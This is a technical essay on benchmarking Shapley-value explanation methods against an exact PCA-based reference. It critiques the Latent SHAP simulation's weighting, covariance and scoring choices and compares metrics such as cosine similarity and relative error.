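Owen and Prieur prove that Shapley value "is preserved under invertible transformations" when each variable is transformed separately. The result does not extend to rotations, because they mix the variables. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) has the same problem, because the transformation matrix cannot be factored out of the Shapley equation. It therefore computes Shapley values for a layer of the network's activations and uses layer-wise relevance propagation to carry them into the new coordinates.

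Re-encodings that lose information can also change an explanation drastically. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped people's ages into ranges in US census data and explained predictions of whether their income exceeded $50,000. In one set of experiments they trained a new model for each grouping, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking for some people, though part of such a shift can come from the new model. In other experiments they kept the original model and changed only the inputs given to SHAP. For one person, replacing the exact age with the median of its range, one of 12, moved age from first place to fifth.

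Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such groupings to hide a model's reliance on age from an auditor. They searched for the range boundaries that made age look least important. With only two ranges, the attributions still added up to the model's original decision for about 89% of people in the income data, so an auditor who checked the sums would often miss the manipulation.

These results do not contradict the invariance proofs, because grouping is not reversible. A 30-year-old and a 45-year-old both fall into "below 50", and their exact ages cannot be recovered from the group. When the original model receives the median age of a range, SHAP explains a coarser function of the person's real age. The nearest equivalent in the PCA test is dropping components.

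Hwang and colleagues also merged racial categories. On data about public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero. They measured that importance by adding the attributions of separate yes/no features, one for each category. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* shows that such a sum generally differs from the value race would receive as a single feature, because splitting a feature changes the number of players in the game. Some of the drop may therefore come from having fewer categories rather than from losing information. The paper corrects this by treating the yes/no features as one player, so a set S contains all of them or none.

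### Components with nearly equal variances

On the circle, every direction has the same variance, so any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid set of principal components. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the input (1, 0) two scores of size 1/√2. For the model x₁² + x₂², knowing either score alone then gives v = ½ + ½ = 1, and both attributions are 0. With horizontal and vertical axes, the attributions were ½ and −½ for the same model, input and data.

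Eigenvalues computed from a sample are practically never exactly equal, so the software returns a single answer. Sampling noise may have decided it. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, work out when to suspect this. They fit one normal distribution in which two neighbouring eigenvalues differ and another in which they are equal, and compare the two with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The result depends on the number of data points n and on the relative gap δ, the difference between the two eigenvalues divided by the larger. The equal version wins if

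δ < 2 [ 1 − n^(2/n) + n^(1/n) √(n^(2/n) − 1) ]

The threshold is 21% with 1,000 data points and about 8% with 10,000, regardless of the number of features. Szwagier and Pennec checked a range of classical datasets, and all but one had at least one pair of eigenvalues below the threshold. The problem affected large eigenvalues as well as small ones. Their criterion is known to favour simple models, but the alternatives they tried gave thresholds of around 10–20% for 1,000 points.

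Near-equal eigenvalues do not invalidate a comparison within one experiment, because once W is fixed, the reference is exact and the method under test explains the same components. But the results may not replicate, since "component 3" in a new sample from the same population may be a different mixture of features, with different attributions. An experimenter who generates the data can prevent this by spacing the eigenvalues widely, for instance by making each one half the previous one.

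With real data, the experimenter can treat the components in a near-equal group as one player. Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the subspace that such components span rather than the individual axes. Rotating the axes within the group reversibly re-encodes a single multidimensional feature, so by the invariance result the group's attribution does not change. On the circle, the group contains both components and receives 0 for any choice of axes. Computing separate attributions and then adding them is not always a valid substitute, for the same reason as with the racial categories.

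### Dropping components and keeping the residual

A natural way to make the transform gradually more lossy is to drop the last component, then the last two, and so on. But PCA orders components by their variance in the data, which may be quite different from the order of their importance to the model.

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the first component holds 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95%, but the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ depends only on the second. If we drop the second component, the remaining one gets an attribution of 0 at the input (2, 1), although the true output is 1 above average. With the model x₁ + x₂, dropping the second component would not change the output. The share of variance kept therefore measures how well PCA reconstructs the inputs, and we have to compare f(x) with f at the reconstruction to see how well the model's behaviour is preserved.

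Adding the residual as an extra feature restores the missing credit. If PCA keeps k components, whose eigenvectors form the matrix Wₖ, then

x = μ + Wₖz + r

where r is the residual. The players are the k scores and r. When r is absent, the splice takes the whole residual of the background point instead. With every player present the splice is x itself, and with none present it is the background point. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background, as they do with a complete transform. In the example, the first component still gets 0 and the residual gets 1.

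Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, also keep a residual to recover the input exactly, but they hold it fixed. They explained neural networks that detect faulty ball bearings from vibration recordings. Engineers diagnose such faults from the envelope spectrum, which contains the frequencies at which the vibration's strength rises and falls. The envelope alone does not determine the signal, so Decker and colleagues store the signal's phase as the residual. Every altered signal keeps the original phase, and only the envelope's frequencies receive attributions. This suits their question of how far the networks rely on the frequencies that engineers would check.

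The residual player is equivalent to all the dropped components treated as one group. If PCA drops only one component, the attributions stay the same, and the residual gets that component's attribution from the complete reference. If it drops several, the attributions of the kept components can change. For example, for the composed model g(z) = z₁z₂z₃ at the scores (1, 1, 1), with 0 for absent scores, the complete reference gives each component ⅓. If PCA keeps only the first component and the residual covers the other two, each of the two players gets ½. Component 1's attribution rises although neither the model nor the input has changed, so a truncated explanation needs a reference with the same grouping.

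### Linear and nonlinear models

If f is linear, each component's reference attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its score and the background average, as derived earlier. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the same formula for raw features and states that it holds for conditional attributions only if the features are independent. The formula also holds for the uncorrelated scores on the circle, because the average of one score does not vary with the other.

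A linear model is useful for checking code because Kernel SHAP on the composed model should give the same values as the formula, to within rounding error. A mismatch points to a mistake in the inverse, the background sample or the order of the components.

A linear model is an easy test of explanation methods because its components do not interact, so there is no shared credit to divide. Sundararajan and Najmi note that for a linear model with independent features, the conditional and interventional definitions give the same attributions as replacing absent features with their means. A method could therefore approximate any of the three definitions and score equally well. If the model includes products or thresholds, the three can give different attributions.

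### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers have one output that is linear in the inputs and another that is not. Logistic regression, which Bitton and colleagues used on normally distributed data with all components kept, computes a linear score and converts it into a probability p with an S-shaped curve. The score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The closed form above applies to explanations of the log-odds but not of the probability.

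Attributions in log-odds and in probability can rank components differently. Suppose the explained input has log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 0.5, and the background sample has three points. One point has log-odds of −9 and differs from the input only in component 1. The other two have log-odds of −2 and differ from the input only in component 2. In log-odds, component 1 gets 9/3 = 3 and component 2 gets (2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33. In probability, component 1 gets about 0.17 and component 2 about 0.25. The first point's probability cannot be more than 0.5 below the input's, however low its log-odds, so converting to probability shrinks the large difference much more than the two small ones.

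*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports the same pattern for models of this type. In log-odds, a feature's Shapley value depends only on its coefficient, its value and its mean. In probability, it also depends on the other features and on the overall variance, and the most important feature can change. The two scales agree when the variance is low, because the curve from log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also finds that the order of the important features differs between log-odds and probability.

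Whether to explain a classifier's probability or its log-odds depends on the application. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* recommends explaining the probability when the goal is to estimate a borrower's probability of default. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) favors log-odds for decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, where attributions in probability become compressed. But using log-odds does not make every classifier linear. On a language task in that paper, an additive approximation to the log-odds had a median R² of only 0.333, leaving most of the variation between sets of features unexplained.

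For the PCA test, the reference and the method under test must explain the same output, but the software can break this match without warning. The Kernel SHAP explainer in the shap library has a setting, `link="logit"`, for explanations in log-odds. With this setting, the explainer averages the probabilities over the background before converting the average to log-odds. In the three-point example, the attributions then add up to about 2.45, whereas the closed form gives 4.33. The experimenter can get the closed-form value by leaving the setting off and passing the explainer a composed model that already returns log-odds.

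## Running a method against the reference: the Latent SHAP experiment

Latent SHAP is meant for readable features that can be computed from a model's input but do not determine that input. Bitton and colleagues say such features typically come from abstraction and aggregation. For example, a bank can add up a customer's card payments into a monthly total, but many lists of payments have the same total. To treat the total as absent, Kernel SHAP would have to run the model on a list of payments with some other total, and that total does not determine which list to use.

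Bitton and colleagues overstate what LIME and SHAP require when they write that both need an invertible transformation for such features. In Lundberg and Lee's formulation, the mapping back to the model's input is specific to the input being explained and only has to turn each pattern of present and absent features into something the model accepts. For a photograph cut into patches, the mapping can replace an absent patch with the average of its neighbours, although nobody could rebuild the photograph from a list of the patches present. Even this weaker mapping is hard to supply for a feature such as "smiling", because switching the feature off requires an altered photograph of the same face.

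### How Latent SHAP estimates the missing outputs

Latent SHAP runs the model only on inputs it can build without an inverse, and uses their outputs to guess the rest. Bitton and colleagues describe eight phases, which reduce to six steps:

1. Draw a background sample of raw inputs and compute their scores with T.
2. Make raw splices. For a set of raw features, take those features from the explained input and the others from a background point. Repeat this for many sets and for every background point.
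3. Run f on each raw splice, and apply T to it as well. This gives a library of points whose scores and outputs are both known.
4. Make component splices, exactly as for the computed reference. These are score vectors, and without T⁻¹ the model cannot run on them.
5. Estimate the output for each component splice by averaging the outputs in the library, with more weight on library points whose scores are closer.
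6. Average the estimates over the background to get v(S) for each set S of components, and fit Kernel SHAP's weighted regression.

Step 5 replaces the inverse. The closeness of a component splice z to the library point zⱼ is

πⱼ = exp( −D(z, zⱼ)² / σ² )

where D is a distance, such as ordinary Euclidean distance, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls off. It is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. A softmax turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1, and the estimated output is the weighted average:

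f̂(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(πⱼ) / Σₗ exp(πₗ)

Here xⱼ is the raw splice that corresponds to library point j. This kind of local averaging is called kernel regression in statistics. When T is complete, each score vector belongs to exactly one input, so the correct value for f̂(z) to approach is the composed model's output, g(z). The PCA test therefore measures how well local averaging substitutes for running the composed model.

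The library can be large. Eight features have 256 subsets, so 200 background points yield up to 51,200 raw splices, and f must be run on each one. Bitton and colleagues do not report how many subsets they used or the value of σ.

### The printed softmax is nearly a plain average

The earlier two-feature example shows step 5 at work. The model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, the explained input satisfies x − μ = (1, −3), and the components are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Let the background be the single point μ, so that the library has four points. The splice with component 1 alone corresponds to x − μ = (−1, −1), where the true output is 3 below its average. Latent SHAP does not have that raw point, but it can compute all the distances from the scores. With σ² = 2, the calculation is as follows:

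| Library point, x − μ | Output relative to average | Squared distance | Closeness | Weight if closeness is divided by its sum | Weight from the printed softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 67% | 31% |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 0.08 | 15% | 23% |
| (0, −3) | −3 | 5 | 0.08 | 15% | 23% |
| (1, −3) | −1 | 8 | 0.02 | 3% | 22% |

The usual form of kernel regression divides each closeness by the sum of all four, which gives an estimate of −0.18. The softmax gives −0.45, and a plain average of the four outputs gives −0.5. None is near −3, because four points are far too few and none lies close to the splice. A larger background would put library points closer to the splice, and the usual weights would then concentrate on them.

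The softmax as printed cannot concentrate weight in this way. Closeness πⱼ lies between 0 and 1, so exp(πⱼ) lies between 1 and e ≈ 2.72, and no library point can get more than 2.72 times the weight of any other. If a library of 1,000 points has one point exactly at the splice and 999 very far away, the exact match gets 0.27% of the weight, even though its output is the correct answer.

If the code follows the printed equation, the estimates for different splices will be close together and the attributions will be much too small. This would barely affect the experiment's score, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attributions. Summing the attributions would reveal the problem, since the total should equal f(x) minus the average output over the background, but Bitton and colleagues report no such check. The code may instead differ from the equation, for example by applying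 the softmax to −D²/σ², which is equivalent to the usual form.

Latent SHAP, as described, also uses the library to estimate two outputs that it could calculate exactly without an inverse. When every component is present, the correct output is f(x), and when none is, it is the average of f over the background. Using these exact values, and constraining the regression to match them, would restore the summation property.

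### The simulation and its results

For the simulation, Bitton and colleagues drew 1,000 points with eight features from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. A point belonged to class 1 if the sum of its first four features exceeded the sum of its last four, and to class 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression on 500 points, and it classified 98.2% of the other 500 correctly. Its errors do not affect the test of the explanation method, because the explanations concern the fitted classifier and not the rule that assigned the labels.

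The transform was PCA with all eight components. Kernel SHAP with the inverse PCA supplied the reference, and the rotated attributions served as the comparison method. The experiment measured the cosine similarity between each method's attributions and the reference for every test point, at several background sizes, including 50, 100 and 200.

They also made the transform inaccurate by adding independent Gaussian noise to each component score. The noise's standard deviation was α times the component's, with α between 0 and 1.

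| Method | Background points | Noise α | Mean cosine with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent SHAP | 200 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Latent SHAP | More than 100 | Below 0.15 | 0.9 to 0.78 |
| Rotated attributions | Several sizes | Several levels | "Very poor performance" |

Bitton and colleagues plot the scores of the rotated attributions, but their only description of them in the text is the phrase in the table. As noise increased, Latent SHAP's score fell more slowly when the background was larger. They conclude that Latent SHAP gives locally faithful explanations when the transformation is relatively accurate.

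At α = 0.15, the noise has only 2.25% of the component's variance, so the noisy scores still have a correlation of 0.989 with the true ones. Yet mean cosine falls to as low as 0.78 at noise levels up to this one, so Latent SHAP needs a more accurate transform than "relatively accurate" suggests.

### Two comparisons, one too weak and one missing

The score of the rotated attributions is almost useless as a measure of how hard the problem is, because it depends on the arbitrary signs of the eigenvectors.

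With eight components, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally valid choices of sign. Reversing one component's sign reverses its rotated attribution but leaves the reference unchanged. For any model, data and input, the cosine between the rotated attributions and the reference therefore averages exactly zero over all 256 choices, because each choice that gives a cosine of c has an opposite choice, with all signs reversed, that gives −c. Latent SHAP doesn't have this problem, since reversing a component's sign throughout leaves all distances between score vectors the same.

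The experiment could have used a much stronger comparison. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the raw features, and so also of the component scores. Someone with the model, the forward transform and a background sample can convert the model's probabilities to log-odds and regress them on the scores. The regression has nine unknowns (eight slopes and an intercept), so nine background points in general position determine it exactly. The fitted function is then the composed model, recovered without the inverse. Kernel SHAP on this function, with the same background as the reference, gives attributions that have a cosine of 1 with the reference.

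This shortcut works because the test problem is simple, and it would fail on most real models. It uses no more information than Latent SHAP has, but it needs probabilities that the computer has not rounded to 0 or 1. A score of 0.93 looks strong compared with the rotated attributions, but weak compared with ordinary regression on a small fraction of the data.

The regression would also be less affected by the noise. Because the noise is proportional to each component's spread, it shrinks all the fitted slopes by about the same factor, 1/(1 + α²), which does not affect the cosine. The remaining error comes mostly from noise in the explained input's scores. For attributions in log-odds and normally distributed data, a rough calculation gives a mean cosine of about 0.98 when α is 0.15. This would mean that most of the drop Bitton and colleagues observed came from local averaging, not from information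 lost to the noise.

The distance measure is one likely source of the error. All the covariances in the simulation are positive, so the features tend to rise and fall together and the largest component is roughly their sum. The rule subtracts the last four features from the first four, which cancels most of this shared movement. Unless Latent SHAP standardises the scores first, its distances depend largely on a component that the classifier hardly uses. Standardising would not alter the reference, so running the method both ways would show how much it affects the error.

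### Agreement with SHAP

The reference is itself a SHAP explanation, so the score measures agreement with SHAP. If Kernel SHAP is misleading in some respect, a method that avoids the fault scores lower than one that reproduces it.

*RelShap* (2026) describes two such faults. The splices can combine values unrealistically, and, as Laberge and colleagues had shown, a manipulated or heavily skewed background can substantially distort the explanation. If the reference and Latent SHAP use the same manipulated background, the distortion affects both, and they may still agree closely.

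Unrealistic combinations are a smaller concern for the reference in this simulation, because the component scores of normal data are nearly independent. They matter more for Latent SHAP's library, which consists of raw splices of strongly correlated features. The method therefore learns from inputs that don't resemble the data to estimate outputs for splices that do. This is harmless for logistic regression, which applies the same formula everywhere. A neural network may behave quite differently on the raw splices than on realistic inputs, a problem the simulation could not have exposed.

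### Noise is a poor stand-in for lost information

Gaussian noise blurs every component a little, by an amount unrelated to the model. The one-way maps that motivated Latent SHAP instead lose information by giving the same readable features to inputs with different model outputs. In the earlier example with the model x₁ − x₂ and one component dropped, the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) have the same score but outputs of 2 and 0, so Latent SHAP cannot determine which output belongs to that score, however much background data it uses.

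The method then returns an average whose meaning depends on how the library was built. For example, the earlier model f(x) = x₁ has two features, which are always both 0 or both 1. Here the one-way map reports only feature 2, which the model ignores. The explained input is (1, 1). Half of the background points are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1).

For one background point of each kind, the four sets of raw features give eight raw splices. The model outputs 1 for five of the six splices with x₂ = 1 and for one of the two with x₂ = 0. Even if Latent SHAP averages only over exact matches, the best case for step 5, it estimates an output of 5/6 when the readable feature is 1 and ½ when it is 0. The estimate is then 5/6 with the feature present and 2/3, the average of the two, with it absent, so the attribution is 1/6.

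The interventional value function would give feature 2 an attribution of 0, and the conditional value function, with feature 2 as the only player, would give it ½. Latent SHAP gives it 1/6, which reflects the proportion of splices in the library that separate the two features. A larger background with the same mixture of points would not change this value.

This situation cannot arise with complete PCA, with or without a little noise, because the scores always retain the features that the model uses. The simulation therefore tests Latent SHAP in a case where an inverse exists and the method is unnecessary. Any test with an exact reference has this limitation, but the simulation could have used a transform that loses information more realistically.

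### An impossible covariance matrix

Bitton and colleagues write that they drew the entries of the covariance matrix uniformly between 1 and 12. Most matrices made this way are not valid covariance matrices, because the covariance of two features can never exceed the square root of the product of their variances. For example, features with variances of 2 and 3 can have a covariance of at most √6 ≈ 2.45, but this procedure could easily give them a covariance of 10.

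If the draws are independent, a pair of features satisfies this condition about 46% of the time. Four separate pairs, covering all eight features, all satisfy it in about 4% of draws. In a valid 8 × 8 matrix, all 28 possible pairs must satisfy it, and larger groups of features must meet further conditions, so a valid matrix would be very rare.

The paper does not explain how this was handled. The matrix may have been redrawn or adjusted, either deliberately or automatically by the software. NumPy's sampler for multivariate normal data, a common choice in Python, by default only warns when the matrix is invalid, then returns samples with a different covariance. Data produced this way are still normally distributed, so the comparison between Latent SHAP and the reference remains meaningful. But nobody can reproduce the data from the description, and the strength of the correlations, which affects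 the distances Latent SHAP relies on, is unknown.

### The printed regression weights

The regression in step 6 gives each set of components a weight that depends on its size. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the weight of a set with s of the n features is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Bitton and colleagues print s!(n − s − 1)!/n! instead. That is the weight from the Shapley formula itself. As a regression weight it is wrong by a factor of s/(n − 1), which changes with the size of the set. For eight components, the two compare as follows:

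| Components present | Lundberg and Lee's weight | Weight printed for Latent SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0036 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | Infinite | Undefined |

The infinite weights force the regression to match the output exactly when all components are present and when none is. In practice, software imposes these two conditions separately. The printed version has neither condition, and at s = 8 it requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

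Even with both conditions imposed, the printed weights give wrong attributions. Suppose the composed model is g(z) = z₁z₂, which ignores a third component, the input is (1, 1, 1), and absent scores are set to 0. The Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0. The correct weights are equal for sets of one and two components, and the regression returns these values. The printed weights are twice as large for sets of two as for sets of one, and the regression returns 5/9, 5/9 and −1/9, which gives the ignored component a negative attribution.

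The error makes no difference when the components do not interact, because the regression can then fit every set exactly whatever the weights. In the reference, the components do not interact in log-odds but do in probability, and Bitton and colleagues do not specify which output they explained. The error may also be only in the write-up. If they used the standard shap package for the reference and their own code with the printed weights for Latent SHAP, part of the gap between 0.93 and 1 could come from the regression rather than the missing inverse.

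### Repairing the test

A few additions would make the experiment much more informative, and most need only a few lines of code.

The first run should use no transform, so that T(x) = x and every component splice is also a raw splice. If the library covers all sets of features, it contains the correct output for each splice, and any disagreement with Kernel SHAP must come from the averaging or the regression. This check would catch both the flat softmax and the wrong weights before PCA is introduced.

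The comparison should replace the rotated attributions with a regression of the model's outputs on the component scores, followed by Kernel SHAP on the fitted function. A linear regression is enough for the original problem, and a more flexible one would suit harder models. The test also needs a method that ignores the model, as a lower bound. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of sixteen explanation methods on images with known important regions, includes four simple baselines for this purpose. Random attributions or a fixed ranking of components by variance would work here.

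The classifier should include products or thresholds, so that the components interact and linear regression no longer solves the problem. To imitate a many-to-one map, the experimenter can withhold some components from Latent SHAP. The withheld components then count as a single residual player in the reference, and the comparison covers only the components given to Latent SHAP. Withholding components that strongly affect the classifier's output, and then ones that barely affect it, would show how the method's behavior depends on the importance of the lost information.

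The data need a valid covariance matrix, which is easy to make by multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose. Repeating the experiment over many such matrices would show whether 0.93 is typical.

### Later work

*Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Latent SHAP paper, keeps an artificial dataset and adds a second controlled one, dSprites, which consists of small computer-drawn shapes with known size, rotation and position. These properties determine the image, so it can be reconstructed exactly from features that people can name, unlike most principal components. Malach and colleagues also apply the method to vision, language and cybersecurity models for which no inverse exists. Ben-Gurion University's record of the article lists one citation in the Scopus database, so other researchers have written little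 about the method so far.

Others working on readable features have kept the inverse or given up the Shapley value. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, attribute a model's output to features such as a signal's trend. They require that switching on all the features return the original signal, and conclude that feature extraction must be invertible. They do this by splitting the signal into parts that can be recombined. Their alternative is to train a new model directly on the parts, which needs no inverse but explains the new model instead of the original.

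*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures that need only the one-way map. The first codes a yes/no prediction and a yes/no concept as +1 and −1, multiplies the two for each example, and averages the products. A value near 1 means that the concept and the prediction nearly always agree. Two variants measure how often the concept holds when the prediction is positive, and how often the prediction is positive when the concept holds. All three are quick to compute, but they describe a whole dataset and do not divide the output for a single input among concepts. They also measure association rather than whether the model uses a concept, so in the example with two identical features, the feature that the model ignores would get the maximum value of 1.

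A third option is to learn an approximate inverse. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that attributions computed through a reconstruction approximately add up to the original model's output if the reconstruction error is small and the model's output does not change too sharply with small changes in its input. They add up exactly when the reconstruction is exact. The paper also warns that these attributions describe the model that works from reconstructions, so any disagreement between that model and the original carries over to them. Latent SHAP's attributions likewise describe the smoothed function f̂, but the PCA experiment could have measured the disagreement between f̂ and the original model directly, because the inverse gives the true output for every splice.

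## Scoring agreement with the reference

Bitton and colleagues scored Latent SHAP with a single number, the mean cosine similarity. The choice is common. *llmSHAP* (2025), a method for explaining the outputs of language models, also uses cosine similarity to compare faster approximations with the standard Shapley value. For a tested answer a and a reference r,

cos(a, r) = ( Σₖ aₖ rₖ ) / ( ‖a‖ ‖r‖ )

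where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Dividing by the two lengths removes all information about size. With the reference (−3, 2) from the earlier linear example, the answer (−6, 4) has a cosine of 1, although both attributions are twice too large and sum to −2 instead of −1.

### What each score measures

Relative error also takes size into account. It is the distance between the two lists divided by the length of the reference, ‖a − r‖ / ‖r‖. For the reference (−3, 2), the answers (−6, 4) and (0, 0) both have a relative error of 100%, although only the first has the right proportions. The table compares four answers with this reference.

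| Answer | Cosine | Relative error | Same top component | Correct signs | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−6, 4) | 1 | 100% | Yes | 2 of 2 | −1 |
| (−2.4, 2.6) | 0.97 | 24% | No | 2 of 2 | 1.2 |
| (2, −3) | −0.92 | 196% | No | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | −1 | 200% | Yes | 0 of 2 | 2 |

The second answer has a high cosine but puts the wrong component first, because the two attributions in the reference are fairly close in size. The last answer reverses the sign of every attribution but still has the right top component, because this score usually ranks attributions by magnitude.

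The answer (2, −3) has exactly the right sum but is otherwise wrong. Chen and colleagues give another reason not to put much weight on a correct sum, because Kernel SHAP guarantees one by construction and any other method's answer can be corrected afterwards by spreading the gap evenly over the features. This correction moves an answer closer to the true Shapley values, but perhaps not by much. For example, it changes (−6, 4) to (−5.5, 4.5), which lowers the relative error from 100% to 98% but also lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.995.

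A wrong sum always means that the attributions are not the Shapley values, but averaging can hide it because positive and negative errors cancel. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to the tokens of its prompt, avoids this by checking the sum for each baseline separately. In the PCA test, the experimenter can take the absolute error of the sum for each explained input before averaging.

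Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the components, and is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. It counts a swap between two trivial components as heavily as a swap between two important ones. With the reference (5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the answer (5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) has a rank correlation of 0.2 but a cosine of 0.998. The answer (5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7) has a rank correlation of 1 but a cosine of 0.57.

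Which of these errors matter depends on how people use the explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 looked at the signs and 18 at the order, and 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

Relative error is still a fair score for Latent SHAP, because it estimates the same Shapley values as the reference. If LIME's coefficients are slopes, the experimenter should multiply each one by the component's score minus its background mean before comparing it with the reference. When comparing signs, Krishna and colleagues count a match only if the feature is in the top k of both explanations, so the signs of negligible attributions don't affect the score.

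Different scores can also favour different methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared a new gradient-based method with LIME and three others on simulated data with known answers. On a linear task, the new method had the higher rank correlation, 0.707 against LIME's 0.696, but LIME had more of the correct features in its top five, 91.5% against 89.5%. Tests on images often use precision or the earth mover's distance instead, but the earth mover's distance needs a spatial layout, which principal components lack.

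### Reading a cosine of 0.93

Latent SHAP's score of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees between its attributions and the reference. Multiplying the attributions by the number that brings them closest to the reference still leaves a distance of √(1 − 0.93²) ≈ 37% of the reference's length. With a noisy transform, Latent SHAP scored 0.78, which corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees and a remaining distance of 63%. Without this rescaling, which requires knowing the reference, the distance is at least as large.

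A cosine of 0.99 still corresponds to a relative error of 14%. *XU-RS* requires repeated calculations of the same explanation to have a median cosine of at least 0.99 and a median relative error of at most 10%. The second condition makes the first redundant, because a relative error of 10% or less implies a cosine of at least 0.995.

These conversions hold for a single input, but 0.93 is a mean over 500 inputs. That mean could come from 500 cosines near 0.93, or from a perfect match on 96.5% of the inputs and an exactly reversed explanation on the other 3.5%. A histogram of the cosines would distinguish these cases.

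### Chance levels and answers that ignore the model

Random directions give the chance level of the cosine. If we choose the axes so that the reference lies along the first one, its cosine with a random direction of length 1 is that direction's first entry. With eight components, the squared entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/8, and the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. The mean cosine is 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. Fewer than one random direction in 100 reaches a cosine of 0.78.

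If we replace all attributions by their absolute values, two random directions in eight dimensions have a mean cosine of about 0.68 instead of 0. For the other scores, a random answer has the right top component 12.5% of the time and the right sign 50% of the time, and its rank correlation with the reference has a root-mean-square value of 0.38.

Random attributions are easy to beat, so the test also needs comparison attributions that use the data but not the model's inner workings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows why with a classifier of handwritten digits that researchers trained on random labels, which left no meaningful pixels to highlight. Integrated Gradients and other methods that multiply by the input still showed the outline of a zero. The PCA reference also includes a factor that depends on the input, since for a linear model each attribution is a slope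 times a distance.

Three comparison answers would be useful here:

- The distance of each score from its background mean, without any slope. This suits scores based on magnitude, such as the top component.
- An equal split of the output difference. For the reference (−3, 2) it gives (−0.5, −0.5), which has the correct sum and a cosine of 0.20. The cosine of an equal split is never negative, so its average is above the chance level of 0.
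- The tested method's explanation of a scrambled model, for example the same classifier trained on shuffled labels, scored against the reference for the original model.

In Sarpong and Commey's example of the third kind, a credit-risk model with 14 features passes because its attributions have a cosine below 0.1 with those of a model with random weights. This threshold makes sense only for an average over many inputs, because with 14 features, more than a third of unrelated pairs of attributions have a cosine above 0.1.

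Several methods can also reach the top of the scale when the model is easy. In *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, three gradient-based methods had perfect scores on four measures of agreement with the known answer for logistic regression, so those measures could not separate them.

### When the reference is near zero

When an input is close to the background average, all its reference attributions can be tiny. If the reference is (0.003, −0.002) and the answer is (0.002, 0.003), the cosine is 0 and the relative error is 141%. Yet no attribution is off by more than 0.005, which hardly matters for a probability. If the reference is exactly zero, both scores are undefined.

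A few such inputs can lower a mean cosine or dominate a mean relative error. Dropping them without saying so would make the result depend on an unknown cutoff. A better option is a pooled relative error, which is the square root of a ratio: the sum of the squared errors over all test inputs divided by the sum of the squared reference lengths. Inputs with tiny attributions have little influence on it.

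The sum can be near zero even when the attributions are large, as in (−3, 3). A percentage error in the sum is then meaningless, so it is safer to report the error in the units of the model's output.

### Error in the reference itself

A difference between the two explanations can come from the reference as well as from the tested method. With eight components, Kernel SHAP can evaluate all 256 sets, but with many more it has to sample them, so the reference becomes an estimate. Covert and Lee (2020) show in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the variance of such estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below a small share of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions, such as 1%. For attributions of (−3, 2), the 1% threshold is 0.05.

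Integrated Gradients has a different numerical error, because software approximates the integral with a finite sum. The same number of steps may not suit every case. For example, in one calculation, *XU-RS* used 512 steps for 123 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

If the reference and the tested method share background points, a reference that covers every set is exact for that background. If each draws its own points, even a perfect method cannot fully agree with the reference. For a logistic regression explained in log-odds, two exact explanations from separate backgrounds of n points differ by roughly √(2/n) of their length. That is 20% for 50 points and 10% for 200, or cosines of about 0.98 and 0.995. Bitton and colleagues do not say whether Latent SHAP and the reference shared a background, but separate samples of 200 would account for only a small part of the gap between 0.93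 and 1.

Rankings can be much more sensitive to the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of a neural network five times, each time with 100 newly drawn background rows. Two runs disagreed about the top feature in 5.9% of comparisons on a diabetes dataset with eight features, and in 42.9% on a credit dataset with ten. Kernel SHAP covered every set of features on both datasets, so the changes came from the background. On the credit data, a method with its own background would therefore do as well as a second run of the reference if it matched the reference's top feature 57% of the time.

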